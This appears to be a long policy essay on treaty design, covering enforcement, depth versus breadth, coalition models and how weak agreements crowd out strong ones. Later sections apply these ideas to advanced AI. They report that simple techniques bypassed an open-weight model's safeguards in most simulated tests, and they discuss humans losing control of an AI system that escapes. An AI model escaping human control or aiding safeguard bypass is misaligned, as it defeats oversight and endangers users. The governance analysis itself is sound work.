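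The 37.19% figure depends on the curves chosen for the example, so it doesn't estimate how far real tariffs could fall. The threat of an endless trade war is also doubtful, because both sides would gain by ending it, and the threat of a shorter one supports a smaller cut. But governments can threaten more than tariffs. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, mentions fines, withheld loans and exclusion from other deals, any of which could make a deeper cut possible.

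The model applies only where a country would gain by cheating while others comply. It doesn't cover rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, because nobody gains by being the only one to ignore them. Downs suspects that young institutions start with agreements like these because mistrust is still high. Their early record would then look excellent, but it would be a poor guide to how members behave once they adopt rules they could gain by breaking.

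### What the arms treaties changed

Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that had greatly changed states' plans without enforcement. They found few among the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945.

The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40% increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. Each side could increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%, counting the cruise missiles the treaty permitted on bombers. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted that the limits closely matched what both sides had planned to build.

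The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these treaties as deep, because that would mean comparing them with the behaviour of a Soviet state that no longer existed when they wrote. This reason is unconvincing for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved. But the aims of Soviet leaders had changed, which supports another point Downs and colleagues make, that new technology, prices, ideas and changes of government have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A shallow agreement may therefore deepen for reasons that have little to do with the agreement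 itself.

They also dispute the claim that breaches are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, was one of the most ambitious arms agreements ever made and one of the most widely broken. It let members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20%, which vague wording can't explain.

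Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the managerial school's belief that transparency improves compliance. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rules made breaches both easier to see and more expensive, the case can't show how much each change improved compliance.

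Trade is a clearer example of a modest agreement that became stricter, but its enforcement also became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper obligations in the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, they also made rulings and retaliation close to automatic. Members of the European Community similarly gave their court more power to punish breaches as they integrated further.

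The GATT's mild penalties may also have been deliberate. Downs argues that governments expected they would want to protect some industries in a severe recession, so they chose penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating but low enough to allow it in an emergency. Greater familiarity with free trade would not by itself have removed that motive.

### Depth and enforcement across fifty treaties

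Downs and two colleagues scored fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five had vague provisions for "appropriate action" or something similar, and ten specified a sanction, fine or procedure. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Downs reports that a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

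This evidence for enforcement is weaker than it sounds. Downs calls the depth scores "admittedly crude". They measure how much members' behaviour changed after signing, so they include changes that would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues had warned against crediting treaties with such changes two years earlier, noting that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

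The correlation could also have several causes. States may sign ambitious treaties only if they include penalties, or the penalties may have made states change their behaviour. Either explanation would support the enforcement school. But governments that care strongly about a problem may both write tougher penalties and cut more pollution, in which case the penalties themselves could have little effect. Downs acknowledges that the cleanest test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but there are too few deep agreements without enforcement to do this on any scale.

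### Can membership change what states want?

Some scholars go further than the managerial school and hold that a weak agreement can create demand for a stronger one. Downs calls them transformationalists. In their account, governments that meet regularly, share information and discuss a problem come to see it differently, and each round of talks makes them willing to accept a little more in the next.

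The theory leads to four rules of design:

- Admit nearly every state, especially those with little interest in the problem.
- Ask for little at first, with few or no targets and deadlines.
- Decide by near-unanimity, so that nobody fears being outvoted.
- Handle breaches by negotiation and avoid coercion, which would make members defensive.

The theory that shallow agreements become deeper over time is the most direct defence of partial institutions, because supporters can say that an institution's early weakness is planned. This also makes the theory hard to refute while an institution is young.

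Downs doubts that governments usually change their minds because of discussion. A water-based substitute made it much easier for North Sea governments to ban oil-based drilling fluids. American support for strengthening the ozone agreement likewise owed a good deal to replacements that large chemical firms had developed. Governments also learn about problems from sources other than the agreement, such as the press and campaign groups. And many long negotiations, such as those over Cyprus or between the two Koreas, have changed very little.

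He and his colleagues also tested the theory on the same fifty environmental agreements. Fourteen had all four transformational features when states signed them. Seven started with a smaller group of states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later. On the crude depth scale, the median small-start agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one, and the difference remained significant after controlling for the number of members. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The small-start agreements increased their membership by 308% on average, enough to take a group of six to about twenty-four.

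These results weigh against the expectation that broad, soft agreements deepen by themselves. But they come from only twenty-one agreements, and those that started small differed from the others in two ways: they admitted members in stages and had stronger enforcement. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Small groups may also have formed around easier problems. More than two-thirds of the transformational agreements appeared to achieve something, and because the test compares them only with a different kind of agreement, it doesn't show whether they were better than no agreement. It also measures how deep the agreements had become, not how fast they were deepening, so it could have missed slow improvement.

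### Starting with the willing

The alternative strategy is to begin with a few committed states, set a strict standard and admit others as they become ready to meet it. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers a rational-choice explanation of why many institutions grow this way. In its model, states' preferred policies lie along a line, and members vote on one policy for all.

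Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a simplified example in which eleven states, ordered from the keenest to the most reluctant, decide by simple majority. If all eleven join, they adopt the sixth state's preference. If only the five keenest join, they adopt the third state's, which is much stricter.

Suppose eleven states would emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units of pollution without a treaty, and that the treaty sets a ceiling.

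| Agreement | Ceiling | Total cut in pollution |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven states, mild standard | 6 units | 15 units a year |
| Five keenest states, strict standard | 3 units | 3 units a year |
| All eleven states, strict standard | 3 units | 36 units a year |

The small group has the stricter standard, but it removes only a fifth as much pollution as the broad agreement because its members had little left to cut. It can remove more in total only if the others join later. Assuming the broad agreement never becomes stricter, the small group removes more over thirty years if all the others have joined by about year 19. If the broad agreement does tighten, the small group has to grow faster.

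Downs similarly frames the choice as whether a small agreement gains members faster than a broad one deepens. He argues that European integration would have been slower if France and Germany had waited for an agreement mild enough for Britain to accept. The states that negotiated the 1997 treaty banning landmines also went ahead without Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

Downs also says the strategy fails unless the founding states gain a good deal from cooperating among themselves. A landmine ban met this condition because many of the countries that wanted it had mines in their own soil. A ban on anti-ballistic missile research among developing states would accomplish little, since the states that mattered would be outside it. Excluded states may also resent rules they had no part in writing and stay out for good. Where only a few reluctant states are essential, Downs thinks it may be better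 to include every state, or all but a handful.

### Does breadth cost depth?

The case for starting small depends on the idea that reluctant members weaken an agreement. Gilligan argues that this idea rests on an unstated assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different emission limits for different countries.

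In one bargaining model, which uses no statistical data, a treaty can set a separate level for each state. One state proposes terms, and if any invited state refuses, bargaining continues. The terms must leave each state willing to sign and comply. In the main example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

| Who joins | Emissions of the four willing states | Emissions of the reluctant state | Total |
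|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The four willing states | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| All five | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Letting the reluctant state in makes the four willing states cut their combined emissions more. They gain from its reduction, so three of them accept much tighter limits in exchange (0.11 units each instead of 0.33). The fourth, which proposes the terms, keeps part of the gain and emits slightly more (0.51 units instead of 0.47).

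Gilligan's result depends heavily on the rule that every invited state must agree. In the example, the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none. It signs because its refusal would stop the treaty. Gilligan calls this a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them. The model also does not apply where all states must meet one standard, as with a common currency or a complete ban on a weapon. The model shows that reluctant members need not dilute an agreement if negotiators can set separate terms and prevent free riding.

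In *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 to test whether demanding features discourage countries from ratifying. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on participation. Offers of financial or technical assistance and most mechanisms for settling disputes raised it substantially. In the working paper, more specific obligations lowered participation slightly, but the effect could have been due to chance. In the version published in 2013, specific obligations did reduce participation.

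This is good news for anyone who wants to add inspections to a treaty without losing members, but a treaty can have specific wording without being deep. The Sofia Protocol was specific, but it required only a freeze. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and WTO, similarly distinguishes depth on paper from depth in practice, which it estimates from how much members trade.

Broad membership may also become less of an obstacle to deep commitments as an institution ages. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups negotiating their first trade agreement have more varied preferences, which discourages deep commitments. They expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements.

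### Why the statistics cannot settle it

The broadest review of what treaties achieve is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice they found that might make these less successful treaties more effective.

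That finding favours the enforcement school, but a review cannot remove a bias that its studies share. States choose which treaties to join, so if those that sign had planned to cut pollution anyway, comparing members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. Studies can also understate the effect, because governments often negotiate over problems that are getting worse. A treaty that slowed the damage may look like a failure because the damage continued.

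Treaty design has the same difficulty. Negotiators leave out penalties that they expect important states to reject, so the treaties with penalties are those whose likely members would accept them. Bernauer and colleagues' finding that enforcement does not deter ratification may partly reflect this caution. The finding therefore does not show that negotiators could add penalties to any existing treaty and keep its members.

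The missing comparison matters even more when asking whether weak agreements grow stronger. A set of signed treaties can show how many of them deepened, but not what stronger agreement governments might have reached if they had refused the weak one. Even if most weak treaties had later deepened, *q0* would remain unknown. Estimating it requires evidence from particular negotiations about what the important governments would have accepted at the time.

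## How much is lost when important countries stay outside?

When willing states go ahead without reluctant ones, they lose whatever the reluctant states would have contributed. How much that matters depends on the problem. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems whose solution depends on everyone's total effort, on the single best effort, or on the weakest participant.

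### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Limiting climate change depends on total effort. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so cuts by half the world's emitters help even if the other half do nothing. Defence against asteroids depends on the single best effort. In an example from a review of *Why Cooperate?*, everyone is safe if one country builds a missile system that can divert an asteroid. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because an outbreak in one country could reinfect all the others.

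Suppose ten countries could each make an effort of 10, and some of them refuse to do anything.

| Countries taking part | Total effort | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Five | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the result depends on everyone's total effort, losing one of ten equal contributors reduces it by a tenth. When it depends on the weakest effort, one refusal means the whole result is lost. Real cases are less extreme. A country that eliminated smallpox at home still protected its own people, but it had to keep vaccinating until every other country had eliminated the disease too. When the result depends on the best single effort, absent countries do no harm unless one of them is the only country able to do the job. The usual difficulty in that case is that each capable country would rather another one paid.

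Barrett treats agreements not to do something separately, under the name "mutual restraint." How much these agreements lose when countries stay outside also varies. Each nuclear test in the atmosphere adds some fallout, so a test ban helps even if two countries ignore it. But a ban on releasing an engineered virus could fail completely after one breach.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

The table holds each country's effort fixed, but members of an agreement may do less when others stay out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that treaties no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. A simple version of the paper's model shows why.

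There are *N* identical countries. Each gains *b* for every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and pays *c* · *q*²/2 for its own cut of *q* units. The next unit therefore costs it *c* · *q*. A country acting alone stops when that cost equals its own gain, at *q* = *b*/*c*. If *k* countries form a coalition, they count the gains to all *k* of them, so each cuts *kb*/*c*. The total cut is

*Q* = (*b*/*c*)(*k*² + *N* − *k*)

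A member that leaves saves most of its costs, but the remaining members then cut less. Measured in units of *b*²/*c*, its payoffs are:

- if it stays, *k*² + *N* − *k* − *k*²/2
- if it leaves, (*k* − 1)² + *N* − (*k* − 1) − 1/2

Staying is at least as good as leaving when (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so a coalition can have at most three members. This limit doesn't depend on *N*, *b* or *c*. With ten countries and *b* = *c* = 1, the outcomes are as follows.

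| Coalition | Total cut | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | n/a | 9.5 |
| Three countries | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Four countries | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| All ten | 100 | 50 | n/a |

All ten countries would be much better off with full cooperation than with none. But a country that left the full coalition would get 81.5 instead of 50, because the other nine would still be cutting heavily. A member of a group of four would also gain by leaving (15.5 instead of 14), while a member of a group of three would get 11.5 whether it stayed or left.

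With a group of three, total cuts are 84 units lower than under full cooperation. The seven outsiders account for 63 of those units because they each cut 1 instead of 10, and the three members account for the other 21 because they each cut only 3. With a hundred countries, a group of three would still add only 6 units to what countries would cut on their own, while full cooperation would add 9,900.

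Real environmental agreements are much bigger than this, with 25 members on average, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This is partly because many of them require little of their members. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) finds that studies almost always predict coalitions that are either small or shallow. The 1992 United Nations climate convention, for example, has nearly universal membership and perfect compliance, but it doesn't require anyone to cut emissions.

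Harstad offers another explanation, in which a gap in a treaty's scope helps keep its members. Suppose a treaty limits emissions but doesn't cover investment in clean technology. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to come back. Countries invest little during a short agreement, because those with more clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts in the next round. The low investment also hurts the absent country, which gives it a reason to join. In the model, such a treaty can hold together a much larger coalition than one that controls both emissions and investment.

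The limit of three also comes from the assumption that each unit of pollution does the same harm. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that full cooperation can be sustained among 200 countries on some problems but not even among three on others. The threat of a catastrophe can make cooperation easier. Barrett (2013) found that if governments know exactly how much pollution would trigger a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, treaties can easily coordinate them. When they are unsure of the threshold, coordination normally collapses.

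### Large absentees and leakage

The loss also depends on the size of the countries that stay outside. Under Nordhaus's simplest assumptions, a coalition with half the world's output aims for half the ideal rate of emission cuts. Because it covers only half the world's emissions, it delivers a quarter of the ideal global cut. If one country with a fifth of world output stays out of an otherwise universal agreement, the world achieves 68% of the ideal cut, including the small cut that country makes on its own. If the absent country has a fiftieth of world output, the figure is 96%. These figures assume that the other members stay, which the coalition model gives reason to doubt.

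It also assumes that outsiders carry on as before, when they may pollute more. If members make pollution expensive, steel and cement production can move to countries outside the agreement. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) calls this "trade leakage". If members cut 10 million tons and outsiders add 4 million as a result, the leakage rate is 40% and the net cut is 6 million tons. The rate can exceed 100% if the replacement factories are dirtier than the old ones.

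Fear of leakage can weaken an agreement even before any factory moves. It was one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Its absence made Canada and Japan worry about competing with American firms, and as a condition of ratifying they insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. That credit lowered the standard for the countries that remained.

Members can offset leakage by taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. This protects their own factories, but it is hard to administer because identical products from the same country may come from factories with different sources of electricity. It also doesn't affect most free riding. Nordhaus notes that the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a border tax would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

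### Penalising the outsiders

Nordhaus proposes a blunter penalty. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested this in a model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
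|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

One of his examples shows how the tariff changes a government's choice. Suppose the price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that gain comes from taxing the remaining outsiders, and that part would disappear once everyone had joined. But the United States would still have a reason to stay, because it would lose about $10 billion a year as the only region outside the club, even at a tariff of 2%.

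A stricter standard can achieve less than a milder one if fewer countries accept it. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with so few members the club had little power to punish them.

These results depend on outsiders not retaliating, which is doubtful when they include a large economy. In 2025 the United States threatened tariffs against supporters of the shipping plan, which shows that an outsider can also use trade against an agreement. Nordhaus also thinks that governments would have to amend trade law to allow the penalty. Barrett warns that tough trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He argues that a single climate treaty covering everything is only as enforceable as its hardest part, so he would rather have separate but linked treaties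 for particular gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best.

### Few countries can build advanced AI

Barrett's coalition result is less discouraging for advanced AI because few countries matter. If only three countries can cause a problem, and all three suffer from it equally, a coalition of those three achieves full cooperation.

American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. An agreement among the United States, China and a handful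 of suppliers could therefore cover most frontier training, which is why some proposals for AI treaties start with these countries.

Such a group could also withhold chips from countries that stay outside. Nordhaus lists being able to exclude outsiders at low cost as one condition for a successful club. Chips should make that easier, because a data centre needs thousands of them and only a few companies sell them. The threat would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips.

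Finished models are much harder to withhold. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

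Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests. The lag behind the best unreleased models is probably longer, since companies may reach a given score well before they release anything.

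### Which kind of problem is AI?

AI systems that can attack software show what a lag of this size means. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had released an open-weight model with similar abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous in its own tests. The model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

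This looks like a weakest-link problem, because one release undid the restriction. But the restriction gave defenders five months. It also resembles a best-effort problem, because one group's work can protect everyone who installs the repairs. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had "started to materialize", but also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

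Restraint by the leading developers prevents a good deal of harm, even when others don't join, if most users install repairs within the lag. It prevents much less where repairs take years, as they may for old industrial equipment. Installation matters because the model in the Firefox tests worked out its attacks from published fixes that had not yet reached users.

Biological weapons fit the weakest-link pattern better. If a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, one unprotected release might be enough, and no software update would repair the damage. Delaying that release would mainly give time to prepare vaccines or screen orders of synthetic DNA. AI-assisted fraud is closer to a total-effort problem. Each careless provider adds some victims, so an agreement that covers half the providers could still help, though less if fraudsters switched to the other half.

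The risk of humans losing control of an AI system is harder to classify. If only the most capable systems pose it, an agreement among the few countries that host their developers could do most of what is needed. If any system above some level of ability poses it, every country that reaches that level matters. If stronger systems could contain a weaker one that escaped control, the danger depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. Nobody knows at what level of ability systems would become dangerous, and this kind of uncertainty made coordination collapse in Barrett's climate model.

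Safety research can also start as one type of problem and become another. A single laboratory can find a better way to test or control models and publish it, but a careless developer still has to choose to use it.

An agreement to stop training stronger models would depend most on which countries joined. At the pace of progress in late 2026, a country outside it that was three months behind would catch up in about three months, though it might take longer if it had been learning from the leaders' models. After that, countries outside the agreement would have the most capable systems, and members would have a growing reason to leave.

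## How can a weak measure prevent a stronger one?

In the break-even calculation, a weak agreement does harm if it lowers the chance of a strong one far enough. This crowding out could happen in several ways. Voters and officials may relax because they think someone is handling the problem. Firms and governments that have adapted to a mild rule may defend it. Any change may come to need the weak body's approval, which a single member can block. Later negotiators may also use the weak agreement's text as the baseline for judging every proposal. Most of the experiments concern the first possibility.

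### When people think the problem is in hand

Suppose campaigners want a law against some harm, and the firms responsible announce a modest voluntary measure. Some campaigners conclude that the problem is shrinking and turn to other causes. Legislators then receive fewer complaints and set the bill aside for other business. The measure doesn't have this effect if campaigners take it as a sign that pressure works and ask for more.

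A weak measure may prevent a stronger one by first reducing support for it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this first step on voters, activists and government officials. They measured support for banning six environmental harms, such as plastic packaging for food and drink, with and without a description of voluntary action by firms. Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

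Industry-wide programmes may have the stronger effect because a small step by every firm can look like a solution, while the same step by half of them leaves obvious offenders. If people judge governments the same way, a mild treaty that nearly every country signs will reduce the pressure for a strict one more than a mild treaty with few members would. This would be a drawback of broad membership that Gilligan's bargaining model leaves out. But participants in these experiments weren't judging treaties, and people may expect more or less of governments than of firms.

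Experiments on climate policy also suggest that a weak measure can reduce support for a stronger one. Respondents considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. The nudge signed households up to a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Some respondents chose between the tax and no policy, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later versions changed the order of the questions, and some replaced the carbon tax with a higher social security tax and the electricity plan with automatic enrolment in a workplace pension.

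| Respondents and strong policy | Support with the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge on offer or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, carbon tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| The same 800-person experiment, costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, carbon tax with costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 people, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| The same 1,208-person experiment, social security tax | 59% | 41% |
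| 641 policy school graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| The same graduates, social security tax | 64% | 54% |

Support fell every time, although chance could plausibly explain both falls in the 800-person experiment and the graduates' fall on social security. The effect appeared among the graduates despite their training. Their results matter because more than half of them had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

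The weak policy displaced the strong one only when both addressed the same problem. In the 802-person experiment, support for the carbon tax stayed at about 44% among people offered it alongside the pension nudge, so respondents did not simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Thinking about the tax first also did not make people less willing to accept the nudge.

Respondents often rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In a final experiment, 60% supported the tax when the nudge came first. Adding a note on how little the nudge would achieve raised this to 72%, about the same as when the tax came first. The note barely affected support for the nudge. A weak measure may therefore do less political damage if its sponsors say how much of the problem it leaves unsolved, though governments that have just signed a treaty have little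 reason to do so.

When companies adopt a practice that a law would require, they might persuade people that the law is unnecessary, or they might alert people to a problem that needs one. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested this with practices such as selling cage-free eggs and using sustainably managed forests. In their two studies, an announcement by companies could increase support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on the respondent's politics.

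The results may be compatible. When a supermarket switches to cage-free eggs, shoppers learn that some people object to cages and that doing without them is affordable. Environmental activists already know that pollution is a problem, so a voluntary programme mainly gives them a reason to worry less. On this reading, a weak agreement would help most with a danger that few people have noticed, and do most harm when the public already wants action. How close the company's step comes to the proposed law may also matter. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the companies had already adopted, whereas Malhotra and colleagues described steps that fell well short of the ban.

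None of this measures the chance that a strong law passes. Among the policy school graduates, support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points but was still 59%, and legislators often ignore larger majorities. But an obscure bill may depend on a small group of activists, and it could fail if a few of them lose interest. Respondents also answered within minutes of reading about the weak measure. If it disappointed them over the following years, they might want the strict one more than before.

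### Firms that act early and firms that have adapted

Firms may count on this loss of pressure. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a contest between a firm and activists who can boycott it. When there is a public regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, and activists boycott to make those rules more likely. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to get it.

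Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. A voluntary programme that costs the industry $5 million pays for itself if it lowers that chance by more than five points. If the programme removes 5% of the harm, the earlier break-even table shows that it does net damage when it lowers the chance of a strong agreement by more than four points. An industry whose sole aim was to avoid the law would therefore offer the programme only if it lowered the chance by enough to do net damage.

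Firms also want to please customers and recruit staff, and some even want stricter laws. Dana and Nadler describe research suggesting that a firm may exceed legal requirements hoping to trigger tougher regulation, which would raise its rivals' costs. They also cite work suggesting that regulators may demand more from firms that have presented themselves as green. A voluntary step can therefore lead to a higher standard by showing what a firm can afford.

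Once a weak rule takes effect, it can also create resistance to a stronger one, even if nobody planned it. Suppose a treaty allows factories to emit 100 units of a pollutant. Firms buy filters that meet this limit, train engineers to maintain them and write the limit into contracts with suppliers. Five years later, governments consider a limit of 50, which would require different filters. Firms that might have accepted 50 at the start now lobby against it, because they would have to replace filters they have already bought. Ministries that have trained inspectors to check for 100 may quietly agree with them.

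Adapting to a mild rule can make firms more willing to accept a strict one when the cheapest way to meet the mild rule also meets the strict one. For example, the large chemical firms that had developed replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals had a reason to favour a stricter agreement. The effect depends on whether the mild rule leads firms to invest in something they could keep using under a strict rule.

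### Increasing returns and path dependence

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how an inferior option can win and then persist. This can happen when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. It usually comes from high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of using what others use, and the expectation that others will keep using it. Small early events can then decide which technology prevails. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of events as well as on people's preferences and the options' merits.

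International rules have some of the same properties. A shared inspection standard is more useful to a country if its trading partners accept the same certificates. Let the value of a rule to each country be

*V* = *a* + *r* · *n*

where *a* is its value to a country that adopts it alone, *n* is the number of other countries using it, and *r* is the extra value each of them adds. Take a mild rule with *a* = 10 and *r* = 1, and a strict one with *a* = 4 and *r* = 3. The numbers are invented.

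| Countries using the rule | Value of the mild rule to each | Value of the strict rule to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 15 | 19 |
| 7 | 16 | 22 |
| 10 | 19 | 31 |

In this example, ten countries choose in turn between a mild rule and a strict one, each considering only the choices already made. The first picks the mild rule because its benefit would be 10, compared with 4 under the strict rule. The second picks it because 11 is more than 4, and the rest do the same. Each ends up with 19, although each would have had 31 if all had chosen the strict rule. A country that then switches alone drops to 4. If six switch together, they break even, and if seven do, they gain 3 each. The remaining three would then want to follow, because staying would leave them with 12 each and joining would give them at least 25.

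The ten countries are therefore stuck only as long as they cannot switch together. An institution that convenes them and lets them switch on the same day would solve the problem. International institutions often exist to do this, so increasing returns alone do not lock countries into a weak institution. Increasing returns would also protect a strict rule if it were adopted first.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a related objection in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They disputed the best-known case of lock-in, the claim that the standard typewriter keyboard survived although a better layout was available. They also argued that when an alternative is much better, someone can usually profit by organising the switch, so large and lasting mistakes should be rare. In the example, seven countries could gain by moving together and all ten would end up better off, so someone has a strong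 incentive to organise the move.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, argues that politics is especially prone to path dependence. A company can earn money from a better product, but nobody can profit in the same way from improving a treaty, because nobody owns it. It is often hard to tell whether a policy is working, so failures are not automatically corrected. Politicians who must face voters in a few years have little reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive in twenty. People who gain power under a set of rules can use that power to protect the rules. Founders of institutions also often make them hard to change so that their successors cannot undo them.

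An institution's founders have good reason to make a standard hard to change if they fear that later governments will weaken it. But if the standard was too low to begin with, the same protection makes it hard to raise.

### A place where one member can refuse

Once an international body exists for a subject, governments tend to send new proposals there, partly to avoid paying for two secretariats. Many of these bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. A member that prefers an existing weak rule can keep it by objecting to every change.

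Joining an international body can give a reluctant state the power to stop keener states from tightening the common rule. Without the body, the keener states could sign an agreement with one another and leave the reluctant one out. They can still make a stricter deal among themselves after it joins, as a group of European countries did when they promised to cut nitrogen oxides by about 30%. But they must explain why a second agreement is necessary, and they may lose whatever checking and technical help the first body provides.

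Consensus becomes harder as membership grows. If each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a stricter rule, a group of ten reaches consensus 82% of the time, a group of fifty 36% and a group of 190 only 2%. If the group of fifty needed only three-quarters of its members to agree, it would almost always adopt the rule. In practice, governments follow allies, trade favours and give way under pressure, which makes consensus easier than these figures suggest. But a government that objects to one change on principle may also object to the next ten, which makes consensus harder.

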